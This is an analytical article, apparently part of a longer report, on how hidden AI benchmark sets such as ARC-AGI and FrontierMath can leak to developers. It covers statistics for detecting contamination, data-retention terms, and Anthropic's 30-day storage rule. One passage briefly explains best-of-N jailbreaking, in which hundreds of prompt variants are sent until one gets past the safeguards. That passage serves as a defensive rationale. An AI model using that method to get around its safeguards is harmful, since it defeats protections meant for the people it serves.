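With the smaller budget, o3's odds were 4.8 on the public tasks and 3.1 on the semi-private ones, a ratio of about 1.55. With the larger budget, the semi-private odds were 7. If the public tasks were still easier by the same ratio, the public score should have been 91.5%, which is what ARC Prize measured. A fixed difference in difficulty can therefore account for all of the narrowing. (The match is partly luck, since each semi-private score has a standard error of three or four points.)

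With the same odds ratio, the gap would be about 5 points for a model that scores 10% on the semi-private tasks, 11 points for one that scores 50%, and less than 2 points for one that scores 95%. The gap should therefore widen and then narrow as models improve, even if every developer deletes every question. An evaluator who wants to use the gap as a warning sign should track the odds ratio over time instead of the difference in points.

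#### How much of a gap is chance

ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to decide whether to accept results from submitted systems. These are programs that outside teams build, often around a commercial model, and that ARC Prize runs itself. It accepts a new score only if the gap is no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2, or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The policy sets no such limits for the commercial models that ARC Prize chooses to test.

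Suppose a submitted system can solve exactly half of all possible ARC-AGI-2 tasks and has seen none of them. If ARC Prize had drawn both sets of 120 tasks at random, the standard error of the difference between its two scores would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 points. The system's scores would be within 3 points of each other only a little more than a third of the time. ARC Prize would reject it in most cases, though it had done nothing wrong.

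The system is more likely to pass if the two sets are closely matched in difficulty. If each set has 60 easy tasks, which the system solves 90% of the time, and 60 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time, its average is still 50%, but neither set can have more easy tasks by luck. The standard error falls to 3.9 points, and the system passes slightly more than half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to be almost certain to solve or almost certain to fail each task. ARC Prize calibrated the ARC-AGI-2 sets on human volunteers, but tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a program.

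The 2025 competition suggests that differences of more than 3 points occur. The high scores on the *ARC Prize 2025* page include 15.42% for the team MindsAI and 11.94% for Guillermo Barbadillo, but their final scores on the fully private tasks were 12.64% and 6.53%. Some of the drop may come from changes to the entries or from fitting them to the live scores. But at this level of accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance alone could explain both drops.

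By the same arithmetic, the check can catch a large-scale leak but not a few tasks accidentally kept in logs. A model that can solve half of all new tasks and has memorized 12 of the 120 semi-private ones would gain about 5 points, less than one standard error. To gain 13 points, or two standard errors, it would need to have memorized about 31 tasks, more than a quarter of the set.

#### When agreement is good news and bad news

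ARC Prize takes close agreement between the two scores as a sign that a submitted system's developers haven't overfitted to the public tasks, but for commercial models it takes growing agreement as a possible sign of a leak. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets should be about equally hard, a model would show no gap if it had seen neither set or had memorized equal parts of both. Training on artificial puzzles in the same style wouldn't open a gap either, since it can raise both scores together. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with Gemini 3.

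For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear even whether models should score higher on the public games or the non-public ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, describes the public games as easier than the private ones. The current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, with higher semi-private scores expected. ARC Prize may have changed its view after seeing more results, but until it explains the difference, outsiders can't tell which gap would be normal.

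A better check would compare the semi-private score with a score on the fully private tasks, which no developer has received through its API. ARC Prize can make this comparison for any system that runs offline. To test a closed model, it would have to send the private tasks to the developer's servers, which would make the tasks only semi-private.

### Reusing a set

A hidden test set is least likely to be contaminated the first time an evaluator sends it to a developer, because only the developer's later models could have been trained on the logs of that test.

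It follows that two developers can take the same test in the same week and still not be in the same position. Suppose that ARC Prize has tested ten earlier models from one company, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and none from a second company. The first company's servers have received the semi-private tasks 30 times. If each run had a 1% chance of leaving a stray copy somewhere, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one copy would be

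1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

compared with zero for the newcomer. The 1% is only an illustration, and real runs wouldn't be independent, because one badly configured log could keep all of them. The number of runs matters mainly for this kind of accident. A company that wanted to keep the questions would need only one.

ARC Prize's rules limit exposure overall but make it unequal. ARC Prize declines to test many models, partly to protect its hidden sets. Large companies with frequent releases therefore receive the tasks most often, while smaller ones may never receive them or get a verified score. If the developer of an open-weight model offers no API, ARC Prize tests the model through another company that hosts it, so the questions need not reach the developer. If ARC Prize published how often it has sent each set to each provider, readers could take these differences into account.

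A stricter evaluator can refuse to test a model whose developer may already have the questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes such a rule at SEAL, a group of private leaderboards from the data company Scale AI. SEAL blocks models that may have been exposed to its prompts through an API, which protects the ranking from one source of bias. But if an evaluator applied the rule to every later model from the same developer, the leaderboard would soon contain only old models unless the evaluator kept writing new questions.

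Other evidence suggests that reuse does less harm than one might fear. Thousands of researchers had compared image-recognition models on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs. When other researchers tested the models on new photographs, the models ranked in nearly the same order, which surprised Sculley and colleagues. Kaggle's live leaderboards have also predicted the final order well, despite thousands of entries. But these contestants all had access to the same material. When one developer of closed models has received a test 30 times and another has never seen it, exposure could change the order as well as the scores.

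### Writing new questions for each round

Sculley and colleagues propose the most direct remedy, which is to use each question in only one round. After the round, the evaluator can publish the set and let outsiders look for wrong answers and unfair questions, which they can't do while it is secret.

Several competitions work in a similar way. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, froze the entries for three months, then tested them on bugs reported in the meantime. In a competition on predicting what proteins do, the organizers chose proteins whose functions were still unknown and waited months for laboratories to publish the answers, so no model could have memorized them, whatever its developer had logged.

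These methods work best in fields where new material appears on its own. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that many fields have no such supply and that frequently refreshed tests cost more to maintain. ARC-AGI's designers have to invent its tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), work on the second version began in late 2021, more than three years before its release. For the third, ARC Prize set up its own game studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and kept 135 of the games for the three sets.

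Testing the games on people was probably not the largest expense. Participants received between $115 and $140 for a session. If each of them came once, the fees were about $56,000 to $68,000, or $400 to $500 for each game that ARC Prize kept. At that rate, 55 new games would require $23,000 to $28,000 in fees, about as much as the single run of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set. The cost of the game designers' time is harder to estimate, and their work is harder to speed up. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of new games is often more difficult than programming them.

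Giving each model its own new questions protects against leaks, but it also makes comparisons between models less precise. If two models each solve about half of their tasks and take different sets of 120, the standard error of the difference between their scores is again about 6.5 points. If they take the same set, they tend to fail the same tasks, so much of the luck cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results on each task, the standard error falls to about 4.6 points. Giving one new set to all the models in a round avoids the loss of precision, but a model released a month later has to wait for the next round or take a used test.

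Comparing one round with the next is harder still. If a developer's score falls from 60% to 50% on a new set, the model may have lost the benefit of a leak, or the new questions may be harder. Retesting an old model can help separate these explanations, provided its developer still offers it unchanged. ARC Prize's new versions don't allow this comparison, because each is meant to be harder and the third tests a different kind of skill. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the four leading models that ARC Prize listed all scored 0.5% or less. The drop from their ARC-AGI-2 scores couldn't show whether exposure had raised those earlier scores.

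Truong and colleagues recommend rotating hidden sets, which would let an evaluator replace only some of the questions at a time. Suppose ARC Prize replaced 40 of its 120 semi-private tasks in every round. It could then compare each model's scores on the 80 old tasks and the 40 new ones, using offline systems to check whether the new tasks were harder. Unusually high scores on the old tasks would suggest that the model's developer had seen them. But with so few new tasks, the standard error of the difference would be almost 10 percentage points for a model that solves half of them. The comparison would give a clear answer only if there were many more tasks or a very large leak.

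## Agreements not to keep the questions

An evaluator who can't write new questions for every round has to rely on the developer's promises about reused ones. The usual promise is zero data retention, which means not storing the questions after the model has answered them. Providers offer it to businesses with confidential data, such as banks and law firms, and evaluators such as ARC Prize use the same terms. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 without that option, and ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on the model.

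### Not storing, not training, not looking

A provider can promise not to store a customer's data, not to train on it, or not to let employees read it. Each promise alone leaves a different gap, though people often treat the three as one.

If a developer promises the chemistry evaluator only that it won't train on her 200 questions, it can still keep them for years, and the longer a copy exists, the more people and programs can come across it. If the developer promises only that employees won't read the questions, an automated program can still select them as training data. If it promises only not to store them, it can still use them as they pass through its systems. A program could record that the model did badly on reaction mechanisms, and the developer could then buy training material on that topic.

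A promise to delete data later is also weaker than a promise never to store it. In 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their data. A deletion date alone doesn't protect an evaluator's questions from such an order.

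### What zero data retention leaves open

Zero data retention limits what a provider keeps but doesn't restrict what its software does with a question before discarding it. For example, under the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's misuse filters check all traffic in real time, whatever the customer's retention terms. OpenAI says its staff can't see the conversations of customers with zero data retention, except where federal law requires it.

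The arrangement can also fail because of an evaluator's mistake. Anthropic's retention terms can differ between workspaces, which are subdivisions of a customer's account. If the harness uses the access code for the wrong workspace, Anthropic may store the whole test without breaking any promise.

Cloud companies add another party, because an evaluator can reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that any retained data stays with Amazon if she uses Amazon Bedrock, whereas Anthropic handles it if she uses Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon. If she uses Google Cloud, the retained data stays on the servers of Google, which develops Gemini. An evaluator who plans to rank Claude against Gemini could therefore expose her test to Google before she tests any Google model.

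Some material can be hidden before it leaves the evaluator's computer. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI agents that operate phones and computers by looking at screenshots, which often show names, accounts or messages. In its set-up, local software covers the private parts of each screenshot and sends only the covered version to the hosted model. The researchers labeled 4,080 screenshots and tested whether eight models could find the private parts. On average, the models found 52.9% of the private items on Android screens but only 13.5% on PC screens, so software that relied on them would leave most of the PC items visible.

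Even perfect masking wouldn't protect most tests, because the question is what must stay secret, and the model has to read it to answer. Masking could help with tests built from real people's data, where retention is also a privacy problem.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for both models to be stored for at least 30 days, both on its own services and on the cloud companies' services. Under the launch-day version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, zero data retention was unavailable in any workspace that could use either model.

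The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, and customers could not opt out, as the research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). The rule applied only to the new models, so customers could keep their old terms by staying with older models.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. A spying operation or an extortion campaign can be spread over many sessions and accounts. If a filter checks each request separately and the company then discards the request, nobody can see the pattern.

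This is a reasonable argument for storing some data, but it creates a problem for evaluators. A benchmark run also consists of hundreds of similar requests, so a system that looks for best-of-N attacks may well flag it.

Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose other than safety. By default, no employee could read it. A small group of approved reviewers could read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged something, and each access was recorded in a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

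These limits protect some tests better than others. ARC-AGI's colored grids are unlikely to be flagged, but a test of dangerous knowledge probably will be. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. If the filters Anthropic uses to choose what to keep are equally sensitive, Anthropic could hold most of such a test long after the 30 days.

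The promise about training may also allow Anthropic to adjust its filters using the stored data, since Forrester lists fewer false alarms among the data's purposes. Fable 5's filters blocked some test questions or passed them to a weaker model, so adjusting the filters on stored test prompts could raise a score without changing the model's weights.

### ARC Prize's refusal

ARC Prize wouldn't send its semi-private tasks on these terms. It said it would publish verified results for Fable 5 if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in The Batch. Some other evaluators also held back their private prompts.

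ARC Prize had reason to object even without suspecting Anthropic of cheating. An exception would have let Anthropic store tasks that its competitors had agreed not to keep. The added risk of a leak was probably small, since Anthropic had promised not to train on the data and would normally delete it after a month. But ARC Prize couldn't measure that risk, and it can't make a leaked set secret again.

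Other evaluators did test Fable 5. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the research group Epoch AI ran it on FrontierMath, where it scored 87% on the first three tiers of problems and 88% on the hardest. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had tested the model before its release. Readers could therefore compare Fable 5 with its competitors on many tests, but not on ARC Prize's verified ones.

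ARC Prize continued to test Anthropic's other models. Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24 and wasn't subject to the 30-day rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many businesses also declined to use Fable 5. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, predicted on a call with investors that Anthropic would "see it in the revenue" and change course, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt something similar. OpenAI instead publicly reaffirmed zero data retention for business customers of its most capable models.

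On September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced a replacement for the rule, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works. The customer keeps the data needed for monitoring in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. If they find any, they alert the customer's staff, who review the material themselves.

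The customer has to choose each of the main protections: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills for the storage. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases starting in the fall. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

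An evaluator who tests a Fable model could therefore be on any of three sets of terms:

| Terms | Who stores her questions | Who may read the stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Temporary zero data retention | Nobody | Nobody, because there is no stored copy |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The evaluator, in her own cloud account | Her own staff, and Anthropic's software |

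Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would help most with tests of dangerous knowledge, because the evaluator would review the flagged questions herself. But her questions would still reach the model in readable form, and Anthropic's software would scan the stored copies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written around the time of the announcement, notes that neither company had explained how its software could scan data the company claimed not to see.

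### ARC Prize's later tests of Fable models

ARC Prize's *Results* now include three Fable models:

| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | 98.5% | 89.2% | none |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | none |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

These are probably semi-private scores, since the figures for Opus 5 in the same list match its published semi-private scores. The dates are the models' release dates, so they don't show when ARC Prize ran its tests. It is very unlikely to have tested Fable 5 on June 9, because it was declining to test that model then.

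The list doesn't give the data terms either. ARC Prize requires zero data retention, and Anthropic announced that option for Fable models on September 1. ARC Prize most likely tested Fable 5 on or after that date, under the temporary terms, though the two organizations could have made a private arrangement earlier. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* had already cited ARC Prize for a score of around 20% by "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3. That score isn't in the list. It may have come from the public games, which ARC Prize could run without exposing anything private.

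The temporary terms give evaluators little security, because Anthropic offers them for a limited time and may change or withdraw them. They are also meant for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A benchmark run with published scores isn't obviously one, so an evaluator should get written confirmation that the terms apply before sending any questions.

### How OpenAI's and Google's terms compare

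OpenAI and Google also grant zero data retention only to customers they have approved. Otherwise, their usual limits of 30 and 55 days apply.

OpenAI has its own plan for detecting misuse across many requests, called Private Safety Processing. It would scan data on the customer's servers, or data on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that OpenAI says its staff don't have. The system would then report only a label for the type of activity. The label could still reveal, for example, that an evaluator's account is running a biology test, but it wouldn't reveal the questions.

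The need for approval can make a comparison unfair. If an evaluator gets zero data retention from OpenAI but not from Google, Google will have a stored copy of her test when it trains its next model, while OpenAI should not. She could ask all the companies for the same terms and leave out any that refuse, but that may exclude a leading model, as it did in June. She could instead publish the data terms and test date next to each score, so readers can allow for the difference.

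### What an evaluator can check

When an outside team submits a program for verification, ARC Prize reads the code to make sure it doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown APIs. With the large developers, it relies on confidentiality agreements and on personal contacts with their researchers and managers.

An evaluator's evidence that a developer is complying is usually the text of the agreement and a setting in her account. Eligible Anthropic customers can also get logs of access to their data and control the encryption keys. These help her monitor the copy she knows about, but they might not reveal another copy that a faulty program had written elsewhere. An independent auditor could look for such copies, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its new monitoring system when The Batch compared them.

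Her remedies are also limited. If ARC Prize has reason to believe a submission targeted its hidden tasks, it can remove the results, announce the removal, and bar those responsible from future tests, permanently if necessary. These penalties could embarrass a large developer, but ARC Prize would first need evidence, most of which would be in the developer's own records. An evaluator who sued for breach of contract would face the same difficulty and would also have to put a figure on her loss. Neither course would make the questions secret again, so her most effective option is to refuse to send them.

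### How far to trust a contract

Contracts are most persuasive as a protection against deliberate cheating. Let G be what a developer would gain by secretly training on a test, q the chance that someone finds out, and L what the developer would then lose. Cheating pays only if

G > q × L

If a better score is worth $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 1%, cheating pays only when getting caught would cost the developer less than $1 billion. A large developer could lose more than that, because it makes similar promises to banks and hospitals, which would have reason to doubt their own contracts if it broke its word to an evaluator. Such customers care about these terms, since Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them on its new system, including a quarter of the Fortune 100.

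Developers also need clean tests, because a company that trains on a test can no longer use it to find out whether its next model is better. Anthropic also announced the 30-day rule, which gave evaluators the chance to refuse, whereas a company that wanted to misuse their questions would have done better to store them secretly.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on q, the chance of discovery, which evaluators can do little to raise. If q is one in 10,000, cheating pays unless the developer stands to lose at least $100 billion. Evaluators also have much less bargaining power than banks. Anthropic credits large companies and their security chiefs in its account of how it designed the new safeguards, and doesn't mention benchmark makers. ARC Prize got the terms it wanted when these companies did, but the interests of banks and evaluators may differ next time.

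Penalties are even less useful against accidents. An engineer who copies a log to investigate a fault isn't weighing a better benchmark score against a lawsuit, and may not know that the log contains a test. If the copy later ends up in training data, the developer may never find out. A promise not to store the questions is more valuable to an evaluator than a promise not to train on them because, if the developer honors it, there is no log to copy.

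## Tests the developer partly owns: the FrontierMath example

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which uses them to test models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI has access to the questions because it commissioned them. To check whether this access affects OpenAI's scores, Epoch withholds the answers to some of the problems and compares how OpenAI's models do on those problems and on the rest.

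### What OpenAI bought

The problems come in four tiers. The first is about as hard as a mathematics olympiad, and the third resembles the exploratory work of a doctoral student. Epoch added the fourth tier, of research-level problems, in July 2025. A model answers by submitting a short program whose output has to match the official answer, often a single whole number. A computer can therefore do the marking, but someone with the answer key has only a few hundred short answers to memorize.

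According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that became Tiers 1–3 and contributed money and technical expertise. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.) OpenAI owns all 300, including those whose answers it can't see. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

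This arrangement gives OpenAI an advantage even if it never trains on the problems. It can run most of the test on its own machines as often as it likes while it develops a model, whereas Anthropic and Google have to wait for Epoch to test theirs. They can't buy the same access unless OpenAI agrees.

### What Epoch told contributors and the public

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems under nondisclosure agreements. Most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them and did not name the company.

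Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers.

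In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly that contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors, before they take part, who is paying and who will see their work.

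Some critics wanted the agreement in writing, which would have made it easier to enforce but no easier to check. The agreement also covered only training, so a company could keep it and still use the test to choose between versions of a model. If the company keeps whichever version scores best on the 237 problems whose answers it has, it benefits from luck, just as a developer does by entering 27 variants on a leaderboard. OpenAI's Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. His statement goes further than the verbal agreement, but it covers only those two models.

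Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, asked OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the problems directly, indirectly or through altered copies. OpenAI had not answered a similar question from Meyer when the article appeared. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

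### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

Epoch published its own results for o3 on April 18, 2025, after OpenAI released the model to customers. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives the model's score as about 10%. The drop from 25% to 10% could mean that the first score depended on leaked answers, but there are several other possible explanations.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's score was higher than Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a better harness or let the model compute for longer, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's model solved about 45 of the 180. If all 180 were also in the larger set, it would have scored at least 45/290, or about 16%, even if it had failed every new problem, and that is still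 higher than Epoch's score.

The test set-up can make a large difference to a model's score. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 20% of the problems with eight tries at each, and 32% with access to a Python tool.

The two o3 models also differed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI told viewers that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its puzzles, said every released version was smaller.

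The best evidence against leaked answers as the cause of this gap comes from OpenAI's own chart. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the chart showed both the 25% and a lower score that matched Epoch's. If the lower score came from the same model with less computing, exposure can't easily explain the difference, because a model doesn't need much computing to repeat a memorized answer. Exposure could still have raised both scores. Epoch's test didn't settle that question, because it used the released model, not the December one.

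### Which problems Epoch held out

Version 1 of FrontierMath had 350 problems. Epoch published 12 of them as examples and used the other 338 for testing. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out how much of the private material OpenAI had:

| Set | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Answers OpenAI had | Answers held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
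| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

OpenAI had every question in Tiers 1–3, so a comparison within those tiers can measure only the effect of having the answers. Training on the question format could raise the score equally on all 290 questions, and the comparison would show no difference.

Epoch withheld 20 Tier 4 questions and their answers from OpenAI. But OpenAI's servers receive those questions whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model. Epoch tested two models, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, by entering the questions by hand on the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out. The questions are now at best semi-private, although Epoch has not given OpenAI the answers.

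#### The June 2026 revision

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, at 42% of the original test. Version 2, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the new totals as 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, again including 12 public ones.

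That page says only that OpenAI has access to "a subset of the benchmark", without the exact counts Epoch gave for version 1. If the only change was the removal of 12 private problems, OpenAI still lacks the answers to between 48 and 53 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and between 13 and 20 of the 41 in Tier 4.

The review may itself have exposed some answers. Epoch started it because OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch first had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, then asked mathematicians to check the ones they flagged. If Epoch put the official answers into the prompts, the held-out answers reached both companies' servers. Epoch could have avoided this by sending only the questions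 and comparing the models' answers with the official ones on its own computers.

### How OpenAI's models did on each part

Epoch has published separate results for three of OpenAI's most powerful models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro, from Epoch AI, are the only ones that include Tiers 1–3:

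| Model and tier | OpenAI had the answers | Answers held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% | −30 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% | +10 |

If having the answers had helped, the gap would probably be positive. Epoch AI gave no such breakdown when it announced the version 2 scores in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

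#### The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3

Epoch describes the 10-point gap as not statistically significant, which is correct. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly −5 to +25 points. The result is therefore compatible with no effect at all, but also with a very large one.

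The formula for memorization from the first section can be used to estimate how many problems GPT-5.4 Pro would have memorized. Suppose that it can solve 42% of new problems of this kind, and that the two groups are equally hard. To score 52% on the problems whose answers OpenAI had, it would need to have memorized about 17% of them, or 41 problems. Its overall score of 50% would then be eight points too high. At the top of the interval, it would have memorized about 100 problems.

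A comparison this small can reliably detect a leak only if it has a very large effect on scores. With a standard error of 7.5 points, the true effect would have to be at least about 21 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of finding a significant gap. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 53 held-out problems. If Epoch had withheld half of the 290 answers, the standard error would have been about 5.8 points.

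The errors that Epoch AI corrected in version 2 provide separate evidence about whether models memorized the answers. Suppose the official answer to a problem was 12 but the right answer is 14. A model that had memorized the answer key would reply 12, gaining a point under version 1 and losing it under version 2. Epoch AI reports that scores rose "across the board" after the corrections and that the models' ranking stayed similar, which makes large-scale memorization less likely. A smaller amount is still possible, because gains on other problems could outweigh a few lost points, and some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers.

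#### The reversed gap in Tier 4

In Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI had not received. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is true, but the result isn't good evidence that there was none, because the held-out problems were probably easier for the model. Knowing the answers to the 28 problems OpenAI had received can't plausibly have made it worse at them.

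Chance alone could also produce such a gap. If GPT-5.2 Pro had been equally likely to solve a problem from either group, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, according to an exact test suited to small samples. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figure is about 7%, which is consistent with Epoch's statement that the difference isn't significant. The second result adds little to the first because both models were tested on the same 48 problems, and many of the same ones were probably easy for both.

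If the held-out problems are easier, a leak can go unnoticed. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 10% of the other 28 problems without help, and that leaked answers raised this to 25%. It would still have scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, and nobody could have told from the two scores that 15 points of the lower one came from leaked answers.

### How Epoch chose the held-out problems

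If Epoch picked the held-out problems at random, they would be easier or harder than the rest only by chance, and the standard error would show how large a difference to expect. None of Epoch's announcements of these results explains how it chose the problems.

The timing suggests that Epoch did not draw the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 at random from the whole set. OpenAI had already used 180 problems when it announced its o3 score in December 2024. The following month, Epoch wrote that it was still finalizing the held-out set, and Glazer described it as under development. Epoch couldn't withhold answers that OpenAI already had, so it probably chose from problems that mathematicians finished later. Those may differ from the earlier ones, for example because Epoch asked for harder problems once models improved or because contributors had used up their best ideas. If the later problems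 are harder, that could explain the whole 10-point gap even if OpenAI's access had no effect.

Matching the two groups of problems by mathematicians' difficulty ratings would help only partly, because models can find easier routes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The mathematician Jay Pantone said that earlier models had solved two of his problems with unintended numerical shortcuts. Random selection handles this better than expert ratings, because on average it spreads the problems with unexpected shortcuts evenly over both groups.

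For future problems, Epoch could collect a complete batch, use a random number generator to choose half to withhold, and only then send OpenAI the other half. It could also publish the selection procedure in advance without revealing anything about the problems.

### Using other developers' models as a control

Epoch can't redo the selection for the existing problems, but it can check whether the held-out ones are easier, because it has tested models from companies that never received the answer key. If those models show the same gap between held-out and other problems as OpenAI's models do, the gap probably comes from the problems. If OpenAI's models do unusually well on the problems whose answers OpenAI has, its access to those answers becomes a more likely explanation.

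The estimate is a difference between two gaps:

effect of access = (A₁ − H₁) − (A₂ − H₂)

Here A is a model's score on the problems whose answers OpenAI has, and H is its score on the held-out ones. The first pair of scores is for OpenAI's model, and the second is for the control, a model from another developer.

For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4, the first gap is −30 points. Suppose a control model solved 20% of the first group and 50% of the held-out problems. Its gap would also be −30 points, so the estimated effect of OpenAI's access would be zero. If the control instead solved 10% and 60%, its gap would be −50 points, and the estimated effect would be +20 points. Whether GPT-5.4 Pro's result is suspicious therefore depends on the control's results.

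This method also accounts for the possibility that OpenAI's models are better at mathematics. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the index for software engineering. A high score on FrontierMath would fit that pattern even without a leak. General mathematical skill raises scores on both groups of problems, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

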